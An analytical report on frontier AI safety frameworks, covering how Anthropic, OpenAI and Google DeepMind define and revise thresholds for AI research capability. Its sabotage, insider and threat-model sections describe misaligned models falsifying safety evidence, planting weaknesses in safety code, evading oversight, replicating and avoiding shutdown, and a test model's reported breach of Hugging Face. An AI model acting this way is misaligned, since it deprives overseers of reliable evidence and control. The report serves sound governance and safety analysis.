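# AI Research Capability Thresholds in Frontier Safety Frameworks, and Whether They Could Serve as a Model for General Scientific Ability

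## How a safety framework ties a model's abilities to obligations

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy stating which abilities of its most advanced models require which precautions. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had published theirs by the end of 2025.

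### The if-then structure

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company promises to take set precautions with a model. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company describes the ability and chooses the precautions before anyone knows which model will first reach the threshold, then tests its models for that ability. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain such thresholds; the other three list precautions without them.

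Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the steps. The company first identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. This minimum becomes the threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a Critical Capability Level. Before first releasing a new model to outsiders, the company runs tests aimed at each threshold. It also sets an alert line slightly below the threshold, because a model might improve past the threshold before the next full round of tests. When a model crosses the alert line, staff examine more closely how near it is to the threshold and plan a response. If the model has reached the threshold, they add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and submit the result to an internal governance body, which decides whether the company can accept that risk.

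OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model at the High threshold could widen an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could open a new route, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement". A panel of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

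OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra is an example from the summer of 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused work on Astra after finding that it might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this finding called for stronger safeguards under the framework.

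An if-then rule gives no protection when a company underestimates what its model can do. That same summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to Constantin's account of remarks by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI has since made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing, which helps explain why companies prefer to wait for a threshold before taking the precaution.

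The obligations triggered by thresholds have loosened. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed separately, for each threshold, what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry list on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind says that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless the whole field adopts them. The argument has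 force, but it lets each company judge when its own commitment stops applying.

### Safeguards, deployment and safety cases

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Security safeguards are meant to prevent theft of the weights or tampering with them. Anthropic's (2026) plans for such measures included requiring several people to authorise any access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from a model in use, or what the model itself can do. They typically include filters on questions and answers, checks on users' identities, and training the model to refuse certain requests.

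"Deployment" can be external, meaning use by customers or the public, or internal, meaning use by the company's own staff and systems. Google DeepMind singles out "high-risk" internal deployments, such as letting a model automate AI research or build the company's security infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also treats the stages separately. It recommends containing models in sealed-off environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

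Internal use needs its own rules mainly because a model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A thief has to reach the weights and a malicious customer has to get past the filters, but a misaligned model that writes code inside the company already has access. Withholding the model from the public does not reduce this risk. Security safeguards help a little, as Google DeepMind points out, because they also make it harder for a model to copy itself outside the company.

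Companies increasingly justify a deployment with a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a given use of a model is acceptably safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached one of the company's critical levels. In September 2025 it extended the practice to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities, according to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The borrowed term may suggest more rigour than safety cases for AI can provide. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it is still building towards safety cases. It doubts that they can easily become as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power,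 because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity.

### The RAND security levels

To say how strong security should be, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a scale from RAND, an American research institute, which published it in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level names the attackers whom the defences should be able to stop in most cases:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
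- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in their routine operations.
- **SL5:** the most capable states, in the few operations to which they give top priority.

The steps between RAND's security levels are uneven. From SL3 to SL4, the attacker changes from a criminal business to a government. Google DeepMind has added a level, "2+", for insiders and for well-resourced attackers without state backing. The levels are also less strict than they appear, because no inspector certifies them. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of concrete measures, and Anthropic writes of security "roughly in line with" a level.

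### Versions and law

The companies revise their frameworks often, so a quotation needs a date. OpenAI (2023) published its first version as a beta, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed the next spring.

| Company | Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research |
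| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits that threshold into two levels |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders whom security must stop |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; separates company plans from advice to the industry |
| | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026 | Smaller revisions, including a clearer AI research threshold (3.1) |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again |
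| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Reduces the levels to High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Second version |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Adds lower "tracked" levels for less extreme risks |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework appears to be its latest, and Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 of its own on its website in late July 2026. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin notes that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and, in OpenAI's view, no longer fits the systems the company is building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still using the 2025 version to assess Astra, and no replacement seems to have appeared by November.

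Since the first safety frameworks came out, lawmakers have made them compulsory for some developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act commits its signatories to defining measurable tiers of risk, but both largely let the companies set the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI address these duties in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

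### A threshold that names a skill

Most capability thresholds concern a model's ability to commit a harmful act or help with one, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon or completing an attack on a well-defended computer network. The AI research threshold instead concerns the ability to do, automate or greatly speed up AI research and engineering, which is the everyday work of the companies' own staff. In METR's table of the threats that each framework covers, six of the twelve companies list AI research or self-improvement by name.

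The AI research threshold is therefore the closest thing in the frameworks to a threshold for research ability as such. This raises the question of whether it could serve as a model for general scientific ability, meaning skill at research across many fields: forming hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing results and inventing methods. Google DeepMind already includes "scientific understanding" among the broad abilities its risk assessments must examine, but only as a contributor to other dangers, and sets no threshold for it. OpenAI expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from science, including from abilities it tracks as hazards, so a company that restricted scientific skill in general would limit much of what it hopes to sell.

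The severity of that restriction would depend on what the existing threshold requires in practice. On a common reading, a company whose model crosses the threshold mostly has to protect the model's weights better and can usually still release it to the public. If that reading is right, a similar threshold for science might restrict users little, but it would also do little to reduce dangers from ordinary use of the model.

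## Why skill at AI research is treated as a hazard

Whether stronger security is the right response to an AI research threshold depends on which danger the company is trying to prevent. Anthropic's first safeguards targeted models that could survive and spread without human help, while OpenAI put that danger and automated AI research in a single category. Both companies later set separate thresholds for AI research skill. Between them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now describe four ways that skill could lead to catastrophe.

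### From self-replication to research

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to tightening its safeguards if a model showed early signs of autonomous replication, which meant gathering money and computers, copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The company drafted five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelled version of its web address and collect the access keys of customers who landed there. In another, it had to write a program that spread to poorly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the tighter safeguards. AI research came up only in early guesses about a higher level of danger, which included a model whose weights would give "a massive boost to a malicious AI development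 program".

In October 2024, Anthropic reduced replication from a threshold to a checkpoint, which would prompt further tests but not automatically trigger safeguards. It said it had chosen replication partly to have a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and it now thought the abilities it had first considered did not warrant the stricter safeguards. Anthropic gave two reasons for the new AI research threshold. AI might advance faster than the company could evaluate the risks, and a model that could automate AI research might soon automate research in other fields. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks, again of two to eight hours, which Anthropic saw as a step towards both replication and automated research.

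OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a single category, "model autonomy", for models that could replicate, copy themselves out of the company, or do AI research without people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split this category up, making "AI self-improvement" a tracked area with its own thresholds. It moved replication to a list for further study because OpenAI considered its account of that threat immature. The company singled out self-improvement for its risk of "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

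Google DeepMind's framework has covered machine learning research since its first version, in May 2024, which also had a separate area for autonomy. That version treated the danger as misuse, in which malicious actors would get hold of a model and build better ones, and left misaligned AI to future versions. By 2026 the framework had dropped the autonomy area and put machine learning research and misalignment under one heading. All three companies have therefore shifted their attention from models that get outside the company to models that do their assigned work inside it.

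### Progress that outruns testing

An AI company could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending harm. As its models take over more of the research, new generations arrive sooner, and dangerous abilities may appear before staff have tested for them or built safeguards. If each generation also speeds up work on the next, the result is recursive self-improvement. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary AI development because AI companies routinely use their own models as tools. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to tell the two apart.

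The company needs only a capable research model and enough computing power to test the model's ideas. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists building "an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain part of the process. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI already estimates that AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

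Anthropic's early testing schedule illustrates how the margin would shrink. In 2023, the company promised to retest whenever a model's "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, or fourfold in a little under five months. At double the rate of progress, a fourfold increase would take about ten weeks, which is shorter than the three-month interval Anthropic had just abandoned because testing that often left teams too little time to test thoroughly.

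The company has to slow down or build up its safety work in advance, because securing the model's weights and filtering customers' requests do not help when nobody has stolen or misused anything. OpenAI says it set its High threshold because it wants to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security before research becomes fully automated. Google DeepMind may test more often if the pace of progress erodes its safety margin.

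Slowing down is harder, because a company that does so alone may fall behind. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global mechanism that would give the world the option to slow or pause frontier development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and doubted that Anthropic wanted one (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing days earlier, and sceptics suspected that the call was a business strategy. Anthropic's motives may be mixed, but OpenAI's chief scientist has also expressed hope for a slowdown, according to Kahn.

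### Theft by someone who can build on the model

A hostile state or a rival developer could steal the weights of a model that is good at AI research and use it for its own research. The thief may then be able to build better models, including ones that surpass the original developer's thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks, whereas stealing a model that is good at hacking provides a hacking tool. Google DeepMind relies on this argument when it recommends exceptional security for models that can fully automate its research.

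A thief would need the model's weights, a large supply of chips, and probably some of the software around the model. Google DeepMind expects a model at the lower of its two AI research levels to speed up progress mainly through the systems and workflows built around it. That would make the weights alone less valuable to a thief, and the company considers this a reason against requiring the most expensive security measures at that level.

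Security safeguards block theft, but a hostile programme might not need to steal a model if it could pay for access as an ordinary customer. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument covering ordinary use as well as theft, even for users backed by leading states. Deployment safeguards would have to prevent hostile use, and they may be ill suited to it. A hostile laboratory's training code may look much like anyone else's, whereas a request for help with a nerve agent looks suspicious.

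Anthropic has changed its view of how much the theft of model weights matters. In May 2025 it wrote that the danger at the lower of its two AI research thresholds generally depended on AI systems sabotaging the company from within, rather than on stolen weights. It has since replaced both thresholds with a more demanding one, and its recommendations for that threshold cover both theft and sabotage.

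### Sabotage by the model itself

When a company hands its research over to AI models, they write training code, select data and run the tests that help decide whether the next model is safe. A misaligned model could use this position to pass its own aims on to its successors or to falsify evidence about their safety. To succeed, it would need broad access, the staff's trust and enough skill at deception to go unnoticed.

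Sabotage could become a danger well before a model can replace a research team. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which requires only "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Google DeepMind likewise sets a lower level for models that can work out the details of their own situation and get around basic oversight. OpenAI lists undermining safeguards among the abilities it is still studying, and gives the example of a model that plants weaknesses in safety code over time.

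Greater research skill makes sabotage harder to detect, because the models then do much of the checking. Anthropic warns that AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment at that stage, so reviewers should consider whether models have manipulated key evidence. Such manipulation would undermine any safety case that relies on that evidence.

Inside the company, the relevant safeguards limit which systems a model can reach and require review of the code it writes, monitoring of its actions, and independent evidence about its aims. These safeguards also reduce the benefit of using the model. If staff must read everything an automated researcher produces, research can go no faster than they can read.

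### Insiders who turn the model to their own ends

An employee or executive might use the company's research models to gain power. Today, an insider who wanted to train a secret model, or plant a hidden loyalty in an official one, would probably need help from many colleagues, some of whom might refuse or report the plan. Automated researchers would weaken that check by replacing some of those colleagues. The insider would still need privileged access and perhaps the ability to alter a model, but internal tools are often less restricted than public products.

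Anthropic goes furthest in addressing this danger. It recommends that companies restrict the ability of all employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on internal use. It suggests measures such as dividing up access and monitoring staff. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models. However, a misaligned model might not search the logs reliably, and someone would still have to be trusted to control them.

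Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders who misuse a model for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, but does not say whether they are sufficient for AI research. OpenAI wants its approach to Critical models to withstand malicious insiders, but does not describe what such insiders might do.

### The companies' own descriptions

| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
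|---|---|---|---|
| Progress outruns safeguards | Other threats "develop very quickly" | Models could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" | "our current oversight practices are insufficient" |
| Theft | Catastrophic harm "via theft of model weights" | An actor could reach "capabilities much more powerful" than those at its other thresholds | No specific account for AI research |
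| Sabotage | Models could "manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed" | A model "significantly undermining human control" | "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself" |
| Insiders | "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" | No specific account for AI research | "malicious actors (either internal or external)" |

A company's safeguards do not always address the danger it describes. At OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, the only specific requirement is stronger security controls. Yet OpenAI justifies the threshold by the prospect of accelerating research, which better security for the model weights would not slow.

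### Whether computing power would hold progress back

The main objection is that research may not accelerate nearly as much as the companies fear. AI researchers have to run experiments as well as think of them, and training a leading model takes months. However many automated researchers a company had, they would have to share the same chips. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed.

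OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that other factors could limit how much AI speeds up research. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that a model at its High level might bring only "bounded" improvements, and that a lack of computing power would still hold it back. It still thought that fully autonomous research "could set off an intelligence explosion", but did not explain how the model would overcome the shortage. Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In July 2026, it also considered a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic would not count its threshold as crossed in that case, because the steady trend might well continue.

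Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who improve the software further, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort, *E*, doubles. Efficiency is then proportional to *E^r*, and because the software now supplies the research effort, *E* grows at a rate proportional to *E^r* too. The percentage growth rate therefore keeps rising if *r* is greater than 1 and gradually falls if *r* is less than 1. They read the historical evidence as suggesting that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They treat slow training and experiments that need a lot of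 computing power as separate obstacles with possible workarounds.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests how serious the shortage of computing power might be by fitting two economic models to data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the simpler model, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so a company could make up for scarce chips with more research labour. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are complements, so extra researchers would soon achieve little without more chips. The severity of the shortage therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can teach researchers enough about large models. The data cannot settle how well automated researchers would learn from small experiments, because people did nearly all the research during that period.

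Even if the sceptics are right, much of the danger remains. A shortage of chips would hamper a criminal group far more than a state with large data centres. It would do little to stop sabotage or abuse by insiders, since neither requires research to accelerate. And even if a company's progress only doubled in speed, its effective compute would quadruple every ten weeks.

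## How the three companies word the threshold

Anthropic now sets its threshold roughly where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. OpenAI sets its upper threshold at five times the 2024 pace, and Google DeepMind gives no figure. All three companies also describe this stage by comparing the model with human researchers. Their definitions are therefore either substitution tests, which concern whether a model can do the work of particular researchers, or rate tests, which concern how much faster AI progress has become.

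Substitution tests and acceleration tests can each miss models that the other would detect. If a model did 95% of a laboratory's work and people did the rest, it would fail any test that requires full automation, yet research might run up to 20 times as fast. If a model could replace a laboratory's whole staff but a shortage of chips kept the pace of research almost unchanged, only a substitution test would detect it. OpenAI and Anthropic accept either kind of result for their most demanding thresholds. Google DeepMind uses acceleration for its lower level and automation for its higher one.

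| Threshold | Kind of test | What the model must do | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Substitution | Help as much as a mid-career engineer assigned to every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, "leading indicator" (2025) | Substitution | Work as a "superhuman" research scientist | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Critical, "lagging indicator" (2025) | Rate | Produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
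| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 (2026) | Rate | Speed up AI progress substantially | "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 (2026) | Substitution | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | The team, at similar cost |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | Substitution | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Anthropic's own junior staff |
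| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | Rate | Bring two years of growth in one | Average for 2018–2024 |
| Anthropic, automated R&D, staff test (July 2026) | Substitution | Replace all research scientists and engineers | Current staff, at up to five times the cost |
| Anthropic, automated R&D, pace test (July 2026) | Rate | Double the rate of progress, plausibly through automation | Past and expected rates without much help from AI |

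### Comparing the model with researchers

Anthropic's 2025 policy contained the most modest job description. A model met its lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate" the job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher". "Remote-only" excludes anything a junior colleague does in person, but "fully" is demanding because even a junior researcher has to notice when a project is going wrong and change course. The test also gets harder as models improve, because staff hand routine coding to the models and an entry-level researcher spends more time on whatever the models still do badly. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached this level. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and dropped the threshold.

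OpenAI's High threshold requires a model's impact to be as great as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". This is a substitution test only in a loose sense, because the model has to match the benefit of an added assistant and does not have to replace a researcher. A model that wrote excellent code but planned poorly could qualify if it helped as much overall. OpenAI measures the help against what the same researchers could do in 2024, so gains from earlier models count towards the total. One assistant each would double the research staff but would not come close to doubling progress.

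At Google DeepMind's automation level, a model can do everything done by "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable. "Any" probably means every such team, which would cover nearly all of Google's capabilities research, but it could mean just one. If one team were enough, a model could qualify much sooner by replacing a group whose work is narrow and easily checked, such as making code run faster on the company's chips. The broader reading fits better with Google DeepMind's warning that such a model could let its user reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time.

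Anthropic's current policy avoids that ambiguity by requiring that the model be able to replace the company's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. Some limit on cost makes sense, because a model that cost a hundred times as much for the same work would not let a company do much more research. Google DeepMind requires costs to be "approximately comparable". If a team costs $10 million a year, a model that did its work for $40 million would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's allowance is more cautious because the price of running a given model tends to fall.

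OpenAI's Critical threshold has no cost condition. Its substitution test is the phrase "a superhuman research-scientist agent", where an agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself. OpenAI does not say whether "superhuman" means better than a typical scientist or better than the best. It also does not say whether speed alone would count, for example in a model that has ordinary ideas but works a hundred times as fast as a person.

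### Measuring the pace of progress

Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies to a model that staff have already used to speed up AI development, resulting in progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company defines neither "substantially" nor the historical period, so an outsider could not tell whether a 20% increase would be enough or whether progress would have to triple. Because the wording is in the past tense, the effect must already have appeared, whereas the automation level depends on what a model can do.

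OpenAI is more specific. Under its "lagging indicator", the model must cause a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep this up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example would be going from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

Anthropic's 2025 rate test, AI R&D-5, used effective compute, the measure that adjusts computing power for better methods. Anthropic arrived at its estimate of 35-fold growth a year by multiplying three factors:

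- growth in the computing power used for training: 4.2-fold
- more efficient algorithms: 2.8-fold
- improvements made after the main training run: 3-fold

A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such growth in a single year. That is 35 × 35, which the company rounded to 1,000-fold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the same figures from the October 2024 policy. They are less exact than they look, because the last factor was what Anthropic called an "informal estimate". A factor of 2 would put the threshold at about 550-fold, and a factor of 4 would put it at about 2,200-fold. A burst of spending on chips could also have satisfied the test with no help from AI, because the test tracked the world's most capable model regardless of why growth had sped up.

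Anthropic's current policy uses rounder numbers to show what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together they give a 9-fold increase. At double the rate, one year would bring what two years used to bring:

9 × 9 = 81-fold

Growth of this kind compounds, so one compares two rates by dividing their logarithms. An 81-fold year is twice as fast as a 9-fold year, because log 81 / log 9 = 2. An 18-fold year is only about 1.3 times as fast.

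Automated researchers can improve algorithms faster than they can build chip factories. If computing power kept growing 3-fold a year, a company would need algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach the 81-fold gain that doubles overall progress (3 × 27 = 81). That is three years' worth of normal improvement in algorithms, so a company that could not speed up its chip supply would have to triple the pace of its software research.

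### Faster researchers and faster progress

Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. As an invented example, suppose that in the same 9-fold year, researchers improving algorithms spend half their time on their own work and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes them twice as productive, a year's research takes nine months: three for their own work and six for the experiments. Algorithms then improve 12/9, or 1.33, times as fast, and become 4.3 times as efficient in a year instead of 3 times. Multiplied by the 3-fold growth in computing power, this gives 13-fold progress, well short of the 81-fold that doubling the rate would give.

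| Researchers' productivity | Pace of work on algorithms | Yearly progress | Overall rate compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 9-fold | 1 |
| Doubled | 1.33 | 13-fold | 1.17 |
| Quadrupled | 1.6 | 17-fold | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 27-fold | 1.5 |

In this imaginary laboratory, researchers could become infinitely productive without meeting Anthropic's pace test. In a real laboratory, researchers with time to spare might design smaller but equally informative experiments, the company could move chips over from other uses, and more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. Even so, a large gain in productivity would probably produce a much smaller gain in the pace of progress.

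Anthropic's own figures from early 2026 show the same pattern. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 had raised productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. In a podcast released that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The invented laboratory's 17% falls within his range by luck, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Even so, Anthropic might have met a threshold based on productivity in February, when by Amodei's estimate it was still far from doubling its rate of progress.

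The distinction became more important with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about fourfold. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, the company did not think this doubled progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. Redwood Research complains that the public cannot tell what "4x" means. A researcher who finishes four days' work in one has gained more than a researcher who writes four times as much code, some of it for experiments that were not worth running before. Redwood Research still considers such measures among the best indicators of how close a company is to automating its research. Productivity may therefore be useful evidence, even though Anthropic excludes it from the definition.

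### Why Anthropic revised its wording

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced both 2025 thresholds with one. It would consider the new threshold met once a model could "compress" two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. As written, the threshold covers research in several fields, but for now the company tests only for AI research.

Readers pointed out that the sentence could mean either that a model doubles the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In the invented laboratory above, the first would mean 81-fold progress in a year and the second 13-fold. In April, Anthropic settled on the first meaning, which is more demanding.

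The April revision removed an ambiguity, but it also changed the threshold in three ways. Anthropic added the staff test, so a model able to replace all its researchers would cross the threshold whatever happened to the pace of progress. It closed the gap in the 2025 rate test by requiring that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, could plausibly account for much of the doubling. It also replaced February's comparison with a historical period with a comparison to the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Unlike a historical average, that rate cannot be observed. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but the policy's own changelog refers more accurately to "some substantive changes".

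The new comparison soon caused a problem. For example, AI progress might be running at 9-fold a year when other sources of growth dry up, perhaps because chips become scarce. Without AI, progress would fall to 3-fold a year, but with AI it would stay at 9-fold. (Anthropic describes this case only in words, so the figures are illustrative.) AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, because 9-fold growth is two successive 3-fold increases. Under the April wording, this would arguably have counted as a doubling, even though progress had not accelerated.

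Anthropic decided in July that a model in this position would not meet the threshold. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest past rate achieved without it. That past rate must have lasted for at least three model generations, so a single unusual jump doesn't count. If the record is 9-fold a year, progress would have to reach 81-fold. The revised test can never be easier to meet than April's, and it will often be harder. In April it was also enough that the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, but since July this has to seem likely.

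Anthropic wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a flat line on the chart is poor evidence of that. The revision makes sense if the danger is progress outpacing safety tests, because a testing schedule that worked last year should still work when the line is flat.

It makes less sense for theft and sabotage. In the example, AI supplies half of all progress, so the model would be worth stealing and would have many chances to tamper with its successors. Anthropic has a separate threshold for sabotage by misaligned models, but not for the theft of a model that is good at research. The balance between scarce chips and AI help could also end abruptly. If chips became plentiful again and AI still doubled the underlying rate, progress would jump from 9-fold to 81-fold without any improvement in the model.

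In explaining the July revision, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something the company can check. There is no agreed unit for the overall capabilities of AI, and effective compute is only a stand-in. Anthropic must also estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and separate AI's contribution to any acceleration from the effects of other changes in the same period, when its staff and chip supply were probably growing too. In August 2026, the company judged that progress had not yet doubled but was less confident than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

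Anthropic suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. Its entry-level researcher test was one such earlier threshold, but the company's experience with it suggests that a lower threshold is not necessarily easier to measure.

### Whether OpenAI's rate test comes too late

A rate test that relies on observed progress cannot give a warning until some of that progress has happened. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* presses this objection against OpenAI's lagging indicator, arguing that the equivalent of about three years' progress could go by before a model meets it. The calculation takes "several months" to mean six:

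5 times the normal pace × 6 months = 30 months of progress

The critic rounds up thirty months, which is two and a half years. Six months of that progress would have happened anyway, so the company would be about two years further ahead than it had reason to expect. On Anthropic's illustrative scale, capabilities would have grown 243-fold in half a year instead of the usual 3-fold.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If "several months" means three, it falls to 15 months. But the calculation also assumes that progress immediately jumps to five times the normal pace. If the pace instead climbed steadily over the previous six months, it would average three times normal during the climb, adding 18 months of progress and raising the original total to four years. The critic's figure is therefore a fair central estimate. By comparison, six months at Anthropic's doubled rate would bring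 12 months of progress, and Anthropic's wording allows it to act on a doubling it only expects.

OpenAI does not have to wait for the lagging indicator, however, because the leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, would be enough to cross the Critical threshold. Acting on it could avoid most of the delay in the calculation, since a company with such a model would still have to put it to work, run experiments and train a successor before progress sped up fivefold, and then keep up that pace for months. The critic goes too far in dismissing this indicator as also too late because the model would already be better at AI research than the best people. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to prompt preparations even earlier.

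The leading indicator would not apply if the acceleration came from thousands of agents working together, none of them superhuman, which would leave only the lagging indicator. A more serious problem, as the critic notes, is that OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for deciding when a model is superhuman. Crossing the Critical threshold can oblige the company to halt development, so it would have a strong motive to doubt an early result. A fivefold acceleration would be harder to deny, but by then the delay would already have happened. The objection about timing is therefore strongest if OpenAI would demand near-certainty before calling a model superhuman.

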